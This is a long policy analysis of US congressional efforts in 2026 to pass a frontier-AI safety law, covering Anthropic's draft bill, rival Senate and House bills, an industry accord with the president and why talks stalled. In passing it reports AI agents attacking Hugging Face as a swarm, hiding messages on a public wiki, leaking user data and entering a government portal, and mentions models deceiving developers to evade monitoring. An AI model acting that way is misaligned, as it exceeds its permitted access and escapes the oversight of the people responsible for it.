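The bill angered safety advocates. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it made him "viscerally angry". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on X over the following days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces much of his answer and disputes most of it.

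The bill set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to be licensed. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Banning payment that depends on the result would not prevent this, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Cimino said that Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators. California's voluntary system for approving assessors might then fill part of the gap.

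To block a model, the department would have had to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would also have had to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. As Calvin pointed out, the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would very likely have done so anyway, because the whole case would have been about that harm, but a law against catastrophes should require it.

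Cimino replied that the power to order a halt is serious and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He compared the procedure to emergency court orders under workplace safety law. That comparison helps his critics because, as Mowshowitz notes, the labor secretary can get a temporary order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz also thinks workplace accidents are the wrong comparison, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would have the government halt the model first and argue afterward. He takes the risk of political abuse seriously but thinks a formal process, open to quick challenge in court, would be much better than what happened to Anthropic in June.

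The requirement that a disaster be "imminent" is probably a bigger obstacle than the choice of court. It is even harder to meet than the requirement of likely harm in *Winter*, because the disaster must be close as well as likely. By the time a disaster is close, the model has probably been available for months.

Cimino correctly said that the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, but California uses them to decide which risks a developer must assess and report. Anthropic's bill used them to decide when anyone could stop a model. It is reasonable to require a report on a danger long before the evidence would justify stopping a model, so a threshold that works for reporting may be too high for stopping one.

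The summer's incidents show the difference. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the OpenAI swarm that attacked Hugging Face at 700 agents. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and entered a nonpublic Australian government health portal. No one has reported deaths or anything near $1 billion in damage. The department could have argued, as Amodei had, that such a swarm risked far more harm than it caused, but it would have had to prove this to a judge who did not have to defer to its experts. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

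The bill would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill might also have blocked Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. State laws on child safety and civil rights would have stayed in force, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

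Preemption would have been easier to defend if the Commerce Department could have tightened the federal rules over time. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, said that a law displacing many state laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This seems the most serious objection, and Anthropic is badly placed to dispute it because its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to fully improve itself by the next year.

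Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. He said that Anthropic wanted any preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the bill already left states' ordinary liability law in place. One reason for including preemption at all, he said, was that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

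Cimino said the court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but this appears to conflict with the bill's text. Politico reported that the bill expressly prohibited any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino may have been describing what the company intended, or the clause may have exceptions that Politico did not mention. A ban without exceptions would have prohibited much of what the government did to Anthropic in June.

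Critics used that episode to explain the bill. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. This is plausible, though a company can fear arbitrary treatment and still want a law. A more practical criticism is that the bill was a poor opening offer. Lawmakers usually bargain a company's proposal down, and they can't ask for much more than the company best known for safety has offered without seeming hostile to the industry.

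### Other companies, trade groups and investors

Much less is known about how the other companies lobbied on the Senate draft. Newsquawk's summary of the Punchbowl report names only Anthropic. Their earlier positions on similar measures offer some clues. The best comparison is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it also would have imposed a duty of care. Another is the European Union's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act.

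More recently, OpenAI and Google opposed AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts economic development bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the provisions, as did the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project.

| | On earlier AI safety measures | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts provisions, signed the EU code, proposed CAISI as the main federal safety institution | Promised outside evaluators access, paused training of its most capable models, signed the White House accord |
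| Google | Objected to SB 1047, opposed the Massachusetts provisions, signed the EU code | Its AI chief endorsed Amodei's essay, and the company signed the accord |
| Meta | Objected to SB 1047, refused to sign the EU code | Signed the accord |
| Microsoft | Signed the EU code, agreed to testing by CAISI | Not among the accord's reported signatories |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Musk supported SB 1047, and the company signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Musk endorsed the essay, and the company signed the accord |

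None of these is a position on the Senate draft. OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that the federal government should set the rules on national security risks, which would be a reason to support a federal duty of care. Meta argued that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing their models, and a federal law could have the same effect. Musk's support for SB 1047 carries some weight because most of the industry opposed the bill at the time, but he called it a tough decision.

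The trade associations had been more consistently hostile. NetChoice had applauded Cruz's plan to waive regulations, and technology associations opposed even California's voluntary system for approving assessors. They probably would not have welcomed a mandatory duty enforced by government auditors.

Some investors object to the principle of placing a duty of care on AI developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that the government should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how companies develop models. In May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described a year-long effort by opponents of regulation to disrupt executive orders, push for sweeping preemption and stall a federal framework. The effort did not stop states such as Illinois from passing their own bills in the meantime.

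### What the safety groups demanded

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and its allies sent Thune and Schumer a letter signed by 20 organizations. Some work mainly on AI risk, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. But the signatories also included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the pro-democracy group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

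Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project.

The breadth of the list was an advantage with senators, who might otherwise have dismissed the letter as the work of a few people worried about extinction. The groups nevertheless agreed to say that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They presented three demands as a minimum:

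- **Binding standards.** The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- **Independent evaluation.** Audits of advanced models should be mandatory, independent and transparent, and should cover models before a company uses them internally as well as before it releases them.
- **A federal floor.** States should remain free to add to whatever Congress requires.

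Whistleblower protections and further rules on children's use of chatbots also deserved attention, they wrote, but were not part of the minimum.

The Senate draft, as Rozen described it, would have fallen short of the demands. Its duty of care was binding, but no one reported that the government would write standards to define it. Audits would happen only if the secretary decided to send someone. The preemption clause conflicted with the third demand, at least for the risks the clause covered. That demand was the hardest for the negotiators to meet because Cruz had wanted to limit state laws all along.

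Anthropic's bill did no better. It required outside evaluation but let the evaluators certify themselves, set no standards, and displaced state laws. Encode and the Secure AI Project, usually Anthropic's allies, had supported it in Massachusetts, but Anthropic could not count on them in Congress.

### Permission to slow down together

Several companies wanted protection from antitrust law, which neither the Senate draft nor the letter is known to have offered. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement. A good motive is not a defense. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court rejected that argument because the law does not allow competitors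 to decide that competition itself is dangerous.

A company can still slow down on its own. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But few companies want to slow down alone while their rivals continue, and AI developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

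Senators had already tried a narrower measure. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense policy bill earlier in the year. Because Congress passes that bill every year, lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail alone. The effort seems to have been separate from the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks. It began before Amodei's essay, so the senators behind it may not have had a general slowdown in mind.

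The administration replied that the companies were "moat-digging", or trying to protect themselves from competition. The charge has some merit, because an agreement that freezes everyone's position benefits a leading company, and all the members save money on training. The danger to competition is greater if the members can also decide what a newcomer must do before training a comparable model. But if only the leaders slow down, everyone else has a chance to catch up, which would increase competition.

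Congress could allow coordination without giving the companies that much freedom. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar rule for AI could cover agreements on testing and the pace of training, but not on prices, customers or hiring.

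A law that bound every frontier developer could make much of the exemption unnecessary, because companies that obey the same government order are not conspiring with each other. The Senate draft might have done this for individual dangerous models. But no reporting suggests it would have let the secretary set a common pace for the industry, which is what the companies wanted to discuss.

### The accord of 29 September

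The companies got an agreement with the president. Earlier in September Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax", and on the 19th he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Thune thought Trump was more flexible than he sounded, and said in an interview published on 23 September that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune also said he considered the threats real.

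Six days later Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and a review of the auditors' findings by an independent committee.

The accord is voluntary. It gave the commerce secretary no new power to demand proof or block a release, and a company would not be fined merely for breaking its commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a developer that advertised audits it never held. But the commission would have to choose to bring a case, under an administration that preferred the industry to regulate itself.

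A New York Times report published on the day of the signing gave new reason to doubt the first two commitments. According to the report, OpenAI staff had warned that nobody was supervising model tests closely enough, and executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. An internal team can't do much if executives can overrule it. The auditors and the committee could be more useful, depending on who appoints them and whether anyone outside the companies can read their findings.

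The accord could replace legislation or prepare the way for it, depending partly on what the companies and the president do with it. Opponents of a bill could now argue that the companies had already agreed to audits. Speaker Johnson, who had said two weeks earlier that the companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, appeared with the executives outside the White House after their meeting. The coalition had already answered this argument in its letter, where it described the companies' earlier promises as progress but said that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

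The accord probably did not directly cause the stall in the Senate. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled before 5 a.m. Washington time on the day of the signing. But senators may have known that an agreement was coming, and some may have preferred to wait for it.

Only some of the AI companies' earlier promises became law. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that they would test models for security risks before release, but Congress did not write those promises into law. In 2024 a larger group promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California required large developers to do so. Voluntary commitments can make a later law easier to write, because legislators can see what companies say they are able to do, and the companies then have trouble calling the same duties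 impossible. A Senate bill could have required the accord's outside audits and given the results to the Commerce Department, and the companies that signed the accord would have found it awkward to object.

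## Finding votes in a divided Congress

Trump and the companies could sign their accord quickly, but the draft bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so Thune needed at least seven Democrats, plus one more for each Republican who didn't support the bill. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers were "all over the map", even within their own parties.

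### Divisions within both parties

Among Republican senators, Josh Hawley of Missouri went furthest in public. He wrote in the Washington Post on 29 September that frontier models should have to undergo government testing before deployment, for national security reasons. He also planned a bill on AI companies' liability, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained.

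Partly for tactical reasons, John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted a much smaller law, which would only require companies to be able to shut down their own models. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably in the lame-duck session too.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who had voted to keep Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, suggested starting by asking companies which "self-imposed regs" they could work under, perhaps with a certificate like the ones factories get for quality management. This would be much less intrusive than government audits, but it would not rule out a federal duty of care, since Congress could later treat the certificate as evidence that a developer had been careful.

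Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed even Kennedy's bill. He had also opposed the moratorium, and both positions fit a general distrust of federal power. The draft combined a new federal duty with limits on the states, so he was an especially unlikely vote for it.

The Democrats were also divided, more over how much to accept than over whether to regulate. Klobuchar was ready to make a deal with Cruz, and Blumenthal already had one with Hawley. Cantwell thought any serious bill had to guarantee government testing. Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted binding technical standards. As far as anyone has reported, the draft did not contain such standards, but Warner and Schatz might still have voted for it.

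Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, introduced a far stricter bill on 23 September, while the three negotiators were still trying to agree on theirs. His bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

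The arithmetic was awkward for Thune. Nobody has published a count of the Republicans who would have refused to vote for any new duty on developers. If, for illustration, there had been 15, the other 38 would have needed 22 of the 47 Democrats and independents to reach 60 votes. The negotiators would probably have had to offer them more testing or less preemption, and more testing could have lost more Republicans. Dropping preemption could have lost Cruz, while keeping it might have lost Hawley, who had fought the moratorium in 2025. The problem would have been much the same with 10 or 20 Republicans opposed.

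The companies could have helped win some of these votes. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 14 September 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks. That might have reassured Republicans who worried about burdening the industry, but it would have been less reassuring to senators who thought the industry already had too much influence over the rules.

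### The rival bills

Five other bills, two of them in the House, competed with the draft for attention and differed on nearly everything the negotiators were trying to settle.

| | Who tests models | Who can stop a model | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune) | Developers give proof on request, and the commerce secretary can send auditors | The government, subject to challenge in court | States cannot enforce laws on "certain risks" |
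| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | The Energy Department | The law bars the release of a model that skips the tests | No preemption reported |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | No testing reported | The developer | No preemption reported |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner, Schatz) | A new board in the Commerce Department, with access 45 days before release | No power to block a model reported | No preemption, judging by Cruz's objection |
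| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu, Moran) | No testing reported | The Department of Homeland Security | No preemption reported |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The government | Some laws on frontier AI fall |

Most of these bills lacked a preemption clause and would have left California's and New York's laws largely intact, which was enough to make them unattractive to Cruz.

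**Hawley and Blumenthal's bill**, introduced in September 2025, was the oldest of the five. It would require developers to submit models above a threshold of computing power to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to set up the testing program, and companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

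That fine is a minimum, so a court or an official could make it large enough to matter to a rich company, whereas the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day is a maximum. But it punishes companies for refusing to take part. A company that took part and got bad results could apparently still release its model, unless the department found another way to stop it. The draft was potentially stronger on this point, because it was meant to let the government block a model that it considered unsafe.

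The bill assigned the tests to the Energy Department, but the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, so Cruz controlled its progress too. By September 2026 it had been in his committee for a year. This is probably why Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress, who could bring a bill to the floor without waiting for a committee.

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act was the Democrats' main alternative. It would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to prepare safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

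The White House asks for up to 30 days under its voluntary program, so Warner's version was longer and compulsory. The delay for a developer would depend on what counts as the same model. Companies often keep adjusting a model until shortly before its release. If each adjustment restarted the 45 days, the rule could delay releases by months. If none did, the version the board approved might differ from the one released to the public. The FRONTIER Act addresses a similar problem by having the Commerce Department define which changes are "substantial".

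The 30-day deadline for ordinary incidents was twice as long as California's, which developers would still have had to meet unless Congress preempted it.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would have required developers to give the National Security Agency their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. It would have fined them at least $100,000 for each day an unsubmitted model stayed on the market. It would also have created a public registry of frontier models and databases of incidents.

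Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than the computing power behind it. It covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The wording about modification is useful because someone can retrain a harmless-looking model or remove its safeguards. But it could also cover a great many models, and developers would have trouble knowing in advance whether theirs were included.

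The September bill more than doubled the July bill's notice period and added binding standards. Warner nevertheless told the Senate that it was "as pared down as possible". He may have meant that he had dropped the registry and the other programs, but a senator who disliked new regulation would probably not have agreed that the bill was pared down.

The two "kill switch" bills differ on who would control the switch. Kennedy's bill would make companies build an emergency shutdown for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026), and the companies would control it. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would also require a shutdown mechanism that a person can activate, but they wanted the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order its use.

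Kennedy's version would have changed little for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic had shown in June that it could withdraw two such models within hours. A switch would be more useful against agents that had spread to other people's computers, the scenario Amodei feared. It would also be hardest to build for that case, because the developer does not control those machines. The switch also could not recall a published model.

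A company-controlled switch also depends on the company's judgment. The summer's incidents suggest that the harder problem may be noticing that something has gone wrong and then being willing to lose money over it. Lieu and Moran's bill addresses the company's possible unwillingness to lose money, but officials can order a shutdown only if someone tells them about the danger. Neither bill is much use without the testing and incident reports in the other bills.

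If Kennedy's bill covered only superintelligent models, companies could also have argued that they didn't have any yet. A narrow definition made the bill easier for Republicans to accept, but it may have excluded the models that had alarmed them.

The FRONTIER Act was the most detailed of the bills, and some of its provisions addressed objections to private auditing. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. Under the House text, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be too risky. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out.

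This would give a verifier a good reason to put bad news in writing. It doesn't fully solve the problem of auditors who depend on a few clients, because a lenient verifier gets paid now and loses its license only if someone later discovers the danger. For a rare catastrophe, that could be too late. Warner's bill avoids the problem by using a government board, but a Republican who didn't want a new board might have accepted this proposal instead.

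The act also defines a "critical safety incident" broadly. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, even if nobody is hurt, as do some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Several of the summer's hacking incidents would probably have qualified. State attorneys general could ask to receive the companies' reports, which would give the states some role even where they lost their own laws.

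The act was the best starting point for a compromise because it already had sponsors from both parties, a complete text, and an approach to preemption that at least some Democrats accepted. The Senate negotiators could have borrowed its definitions and licensing system and added their own duty of care, but there is no sign that they tried. Senators often prefer to write their own bills, and Cruz and Klobuchar may have had objections to this one they never made public.

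### Two requests for unanimous consent

Kennedy and Warner, the sponsors of the two newest Senate alternatives, each asked the Senate to pass his bill without a vote. Senators normally use this shortcut for bills that no one opposes. Some also use it for bills they expect to fail, because it forces an opponent to object publicly on the floor.

The day before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's, Hawley's or Sanders's bill to advance. Kennedy said he did not know whether anyone would object. He made his request on the evening of 16 September, and Paul objected.

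Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before anyone understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry before debating how to regulate it, as Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported. Bolt agreed with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall.

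Paul's complaint about the procedure was reasonable. A bill that passes this way gets no debate or amendments, and a badly written definition of superintelligence could have caused trouble for years. His description of the bill was less fair, since a requirement to build an off switch is not a plan to regulate a whole industry. Congress had also had plenty of time for hearings. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together to discuss AI.

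Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything about AI. He exaggerated a little, because Hawley was campaigning for mandatory tests and Thune, the caucus's leader, was negotiating a bill. But Kennedy had failed even though he had asked for about the least a safety bill could require.

Warner tried on Tuesday 29 September, a few hours after Everett and Gold reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled. He said every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Schatz asked whether senators could trust companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited the incidents that companies had recently disclosed and said the bill could be part of a more comprehensive approach.

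Cruz objected. He told the Senate that he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Roll Call reports four reasons for his objection:

- Warner's bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and Cruz preferred a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.
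- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and a strong law needed both parties.

The first reason can be reconciled with the draft, even though the draft would have given the same department the power to demand proof and send auditors. Cruz could consistently accept a department that examined individual companies and reject one that made general rules. Warner's board could have written binding standards for the whole industry, whereas Rozen's sources mentioned no such power in the draft and said that companies could go to court to challenge a decision to block a model.

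Cruz's complaint about closed lawmaking was harder to defend. Warner's bill did not have a number yet and had not been through a committee, but Cruz's own bill was no more open. Lobbyists had been commenting on it for weeks, and the public had never seen it.

Preemption was probably the most important of the four. If Warner's bill had passed, Democrats would already have had a federal safety law and little reason to give up state laws to get one. Cruz could therefore block Warner's bill and still sincerely want a deal with Klobuchar, and blocking it even helped him get one on his own terms.

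Cruz had more to gain from an agreement than from endless talks. He had spent more than a year trying to limit state laws, and he needed Democratic votes to succeed. He also told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" by the lack of an agreement. A less charitable explanation is that the talks gave him an excuse to stop other bills while still saying that he was working on the problem. This suspicion is not unreasonable, because he had helped to keep several AI bills out of must-pass legislation in 2024.

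Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate had just passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. He expected Congress to stay away until after the election. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before then.

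The two objections are weaker evidence about the draft's chances than they may seem, because one opponent was enough to stop each bill, while the draft could have survived 40 opponents. Warner's and Kennedy's bills might each have had a majority, but the Senate never voted on either. The objections did show that nobody could pass a safety bill quickly, so any bill would need floor time, which only Thune could provide.

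### The House and its speaker

A bill can pass the House by a simple majority, so the sponsors of an AI bill would have needed fewer votes from the other party there than in the Senate. But the speaker, Mike Johnson, largely decides what the House votes on, and he did not want a vote on AI before the election. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. He also signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, according to Solender.

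Johnson still did not commit to writing a bill after the White House meeting on 29 September. He promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and go on deliberating, and pointed instead to the companies' promises of internal controls and outside review. The document that Trump and the executives signed that day left slightly more room for legislation than Johnson did, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

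Johnson's refusal also made agreement harder in the Senate. A Republican senator who voted for the draft would have annoyed some donors and perhaps the president, for a bill that the House might never take up. Democrats would have had to publicly accept limits on state laws and could have ended up with nothing in return. The negotiators might have persuaded more senators if Johnson had at least promised a House vote.

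House members can force a vote over the speaker's objection with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, a majority of the House. They used one in November 2025 to get a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Only a few Republicans had to sign, because nearly all the Democrats did. An AI petition would have been harder because Democrats did not agree on one bill, the procedure takes weeks, and the House was about to go home. Republicans such as Obernolte, who wanted a law but had to work with Johnson, would have had to defy him openly.

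Supporters of regulation in the House were mostly preparing for later. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus planned to start work on a federal framework. Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. A select committee can hold hearings on subjects normally split among several committees, but it usually cannot send bills to the floor, so this one would have helped more with debating regulation than with passing it.

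State law remained an obstacle to agreement between the two chambers. Two House plans in November would let states keep laws stronger than the federal standard, as the safety groups had asked the Senate to do in September. Such a plan might attract Democrats who thought the draft gave away too much. But it would remove the main thing Cruz wanted from a deal, and a bill's supporters in the Senate would then have to replace his vote and the votes of Republicans who agreed with him.

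## Reaching agreement before the election, and why the talks stalled

The two chambers never had to settle their differences over state law, because the three senators didn't finish their own bill. In late summer and autumn, the press gave dates for a committee vote or a new bill, but each date passed without either.

### From the July markup to the standstill

Cruz reportedly wanted his committee to vote on AI bills on 29 July. As of 21 July, IAPP counted only 33 days left in the year when both chambers would be in session.

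He was most likely thinking then of Blackburn's package, and probably not of the bills that drew attention in September. Her package combined the Kids Online Safety Act with limits on state AI laws and a proposal on AI and copyright. She and Cruz met Trump at the White House on 20 July and left without his final endorsement, which IAPP thought Cruz would want before taking the package to his committee. Nobody has reported that the markup took place. Sam Altman was on Capitol Hill that day to meet Cruz, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The missed date suggests that Cruz was reluctant to hold a markup without the president's support, but it is poor evidence that the talks with Klobuchar were already in trouble.

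The prospects looked much better on 10 September, but the prediction that the senators might introduce a bill the following week came from Gold's anonymous sources, and people close to a negotiation often have reasons to make it sound nearly finished. Neither Klobuchar nor Cruz gave a date in their public statements about the talks, although Klobuchar said it was time to "act now and not wait".

A day later Gold reported that disagreements over how far the bill should go pointed to "a rocky road ahead", though she still considered it the most likely route to action that year. The mood had probably not changed overnight, since Cantwell had published her concerns on 9 September, before the optimistic report appeared.

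Thune gave the effort its strongest public support on Monday 14 September, when he defended guardrails against the gravest threats. The next day he sounded less sure, telling Roll Call that the bill was the "right approach" but that "we'll see if, with everything going on right now … if it gets any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, who counts Republican votes, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote. Several Republican senators said after their policy lunch that day that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

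On 16 September, the week the bill was due, Everett and Gold described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut". Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but he had already signaled that the House would not act before it left. On 25 September, Nix's *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026) found "little agreement" among lawmakers on what to do.

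The standstill became public four days later. Everett and Gold wrote that it was by then unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, let alone vote on one.

### What the negotiators said about it

Cruz told Everett and Gold that the senators did not yet have bipartisan agreement, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". He had been saying since June that a markup depended on agreement between the parties.

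It isn't clear whose agreement Cruz meant. He may have been unable to settle the text with Klobuchar, or the two may have been fairly close while Cantwell and the committee's other Democrats were not. Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have approved a bill without Democratic votes, so Cruz was choosing to wait. That was sensible if he wanted a law, since a party-line bill would have failed on the Senate floor.

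Klobuchar also said there would be no committee action before the election. Her earlier call for testing with government experts helps show her terms more than it explains why the talks stalled. On 14 September she had told Rozen she was still working toward a bipartisan agreement.

Thune voiced his doubt about "traction" two weeks before the standstill became public. The remark was slightly odd because, as majority leader, he could have given the bill floor time himself. He most likely meant that he did not have the votes, or that other business came first. He continued to defend the idea of a law, and on 23 September he was still suggesting that Trump might accept guardrails.

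None of the three publicly blamed another. This may have been ordinary courtesy between people who hoped to resume talking.

### Which explanations hold up

Six explanations for the stall are plausible, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Explanation | Where it comes from | When the evidence appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The senators disagreed about the bill | Cruz, on the record, and Gold's reporting | 11 to 29 September |
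| Congress ran out of time | Barrasso, on the record, and the congressional calendar | July to September |
| Trump opposed new rules | His own posts and remarks | 14 September |
| Democrats disagreed among themselves | Cantwell and others, on the record | From 9 September |
| Anthropic objected | Anonymous sources, through Punchbowl | About 22 October |
| Some people expected better terms after the election | Inference from both parties' interests | Before and after the election |

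The best-supported explanation for why the talks stalled is disagreement about the bill itself. Cruz gave it as the reason, and the press had described it since 11 September. When Rozen wrote on 14 September, the bill was supposedly days away, but the negotiators still had not settled the major question of how much power the government would have to block a model.

"We don't have agreement" does little to explain why the talks stalled, and Cruz didn't say which provision was the obstacle. It could plausibly have been the power to block releases, mandatory testing or state law. The answer matters to anyone who wants to revive the bill, because better drafting might resolve a dispute over the blocking power, while a dispute over state law would be about what each side wanted from the deal.

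Time was certainly short for passing a new law before the election. On 11 September the House had one week left in session and the Senate three. Opponents of a bill can force the Senate through two rounds of procedure, one to take up the bill and another to finish it. In each round, supporters file a motion to end debate, wait until the second day after filing, find 60 votes, and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. This takes roughly a week of floor time if everything goes well, and the committee needed time before that. The House would almost certainly have gone home before it received the bill.

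So even on the day of the most optimistic report, the realistic goals were to introduce a bill, hold a markup and perhaps pass it in the Senate. Lack of time explains why Congress did not pass the bill, but it does not explain why the senators did not introduce it or hold a markup, or why nobody outside the talks saw it. Introducing a bill takes a few minutes, and three weeks was long enough for a markup. The senators could also have published a text in September and left the votes for the lame-duck session.

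Time may have mattered indirectly. The House was leaving and no bill could become law before the election, so nobody had to make a painful concession that week. A real deadline might have forced the senators to choose.

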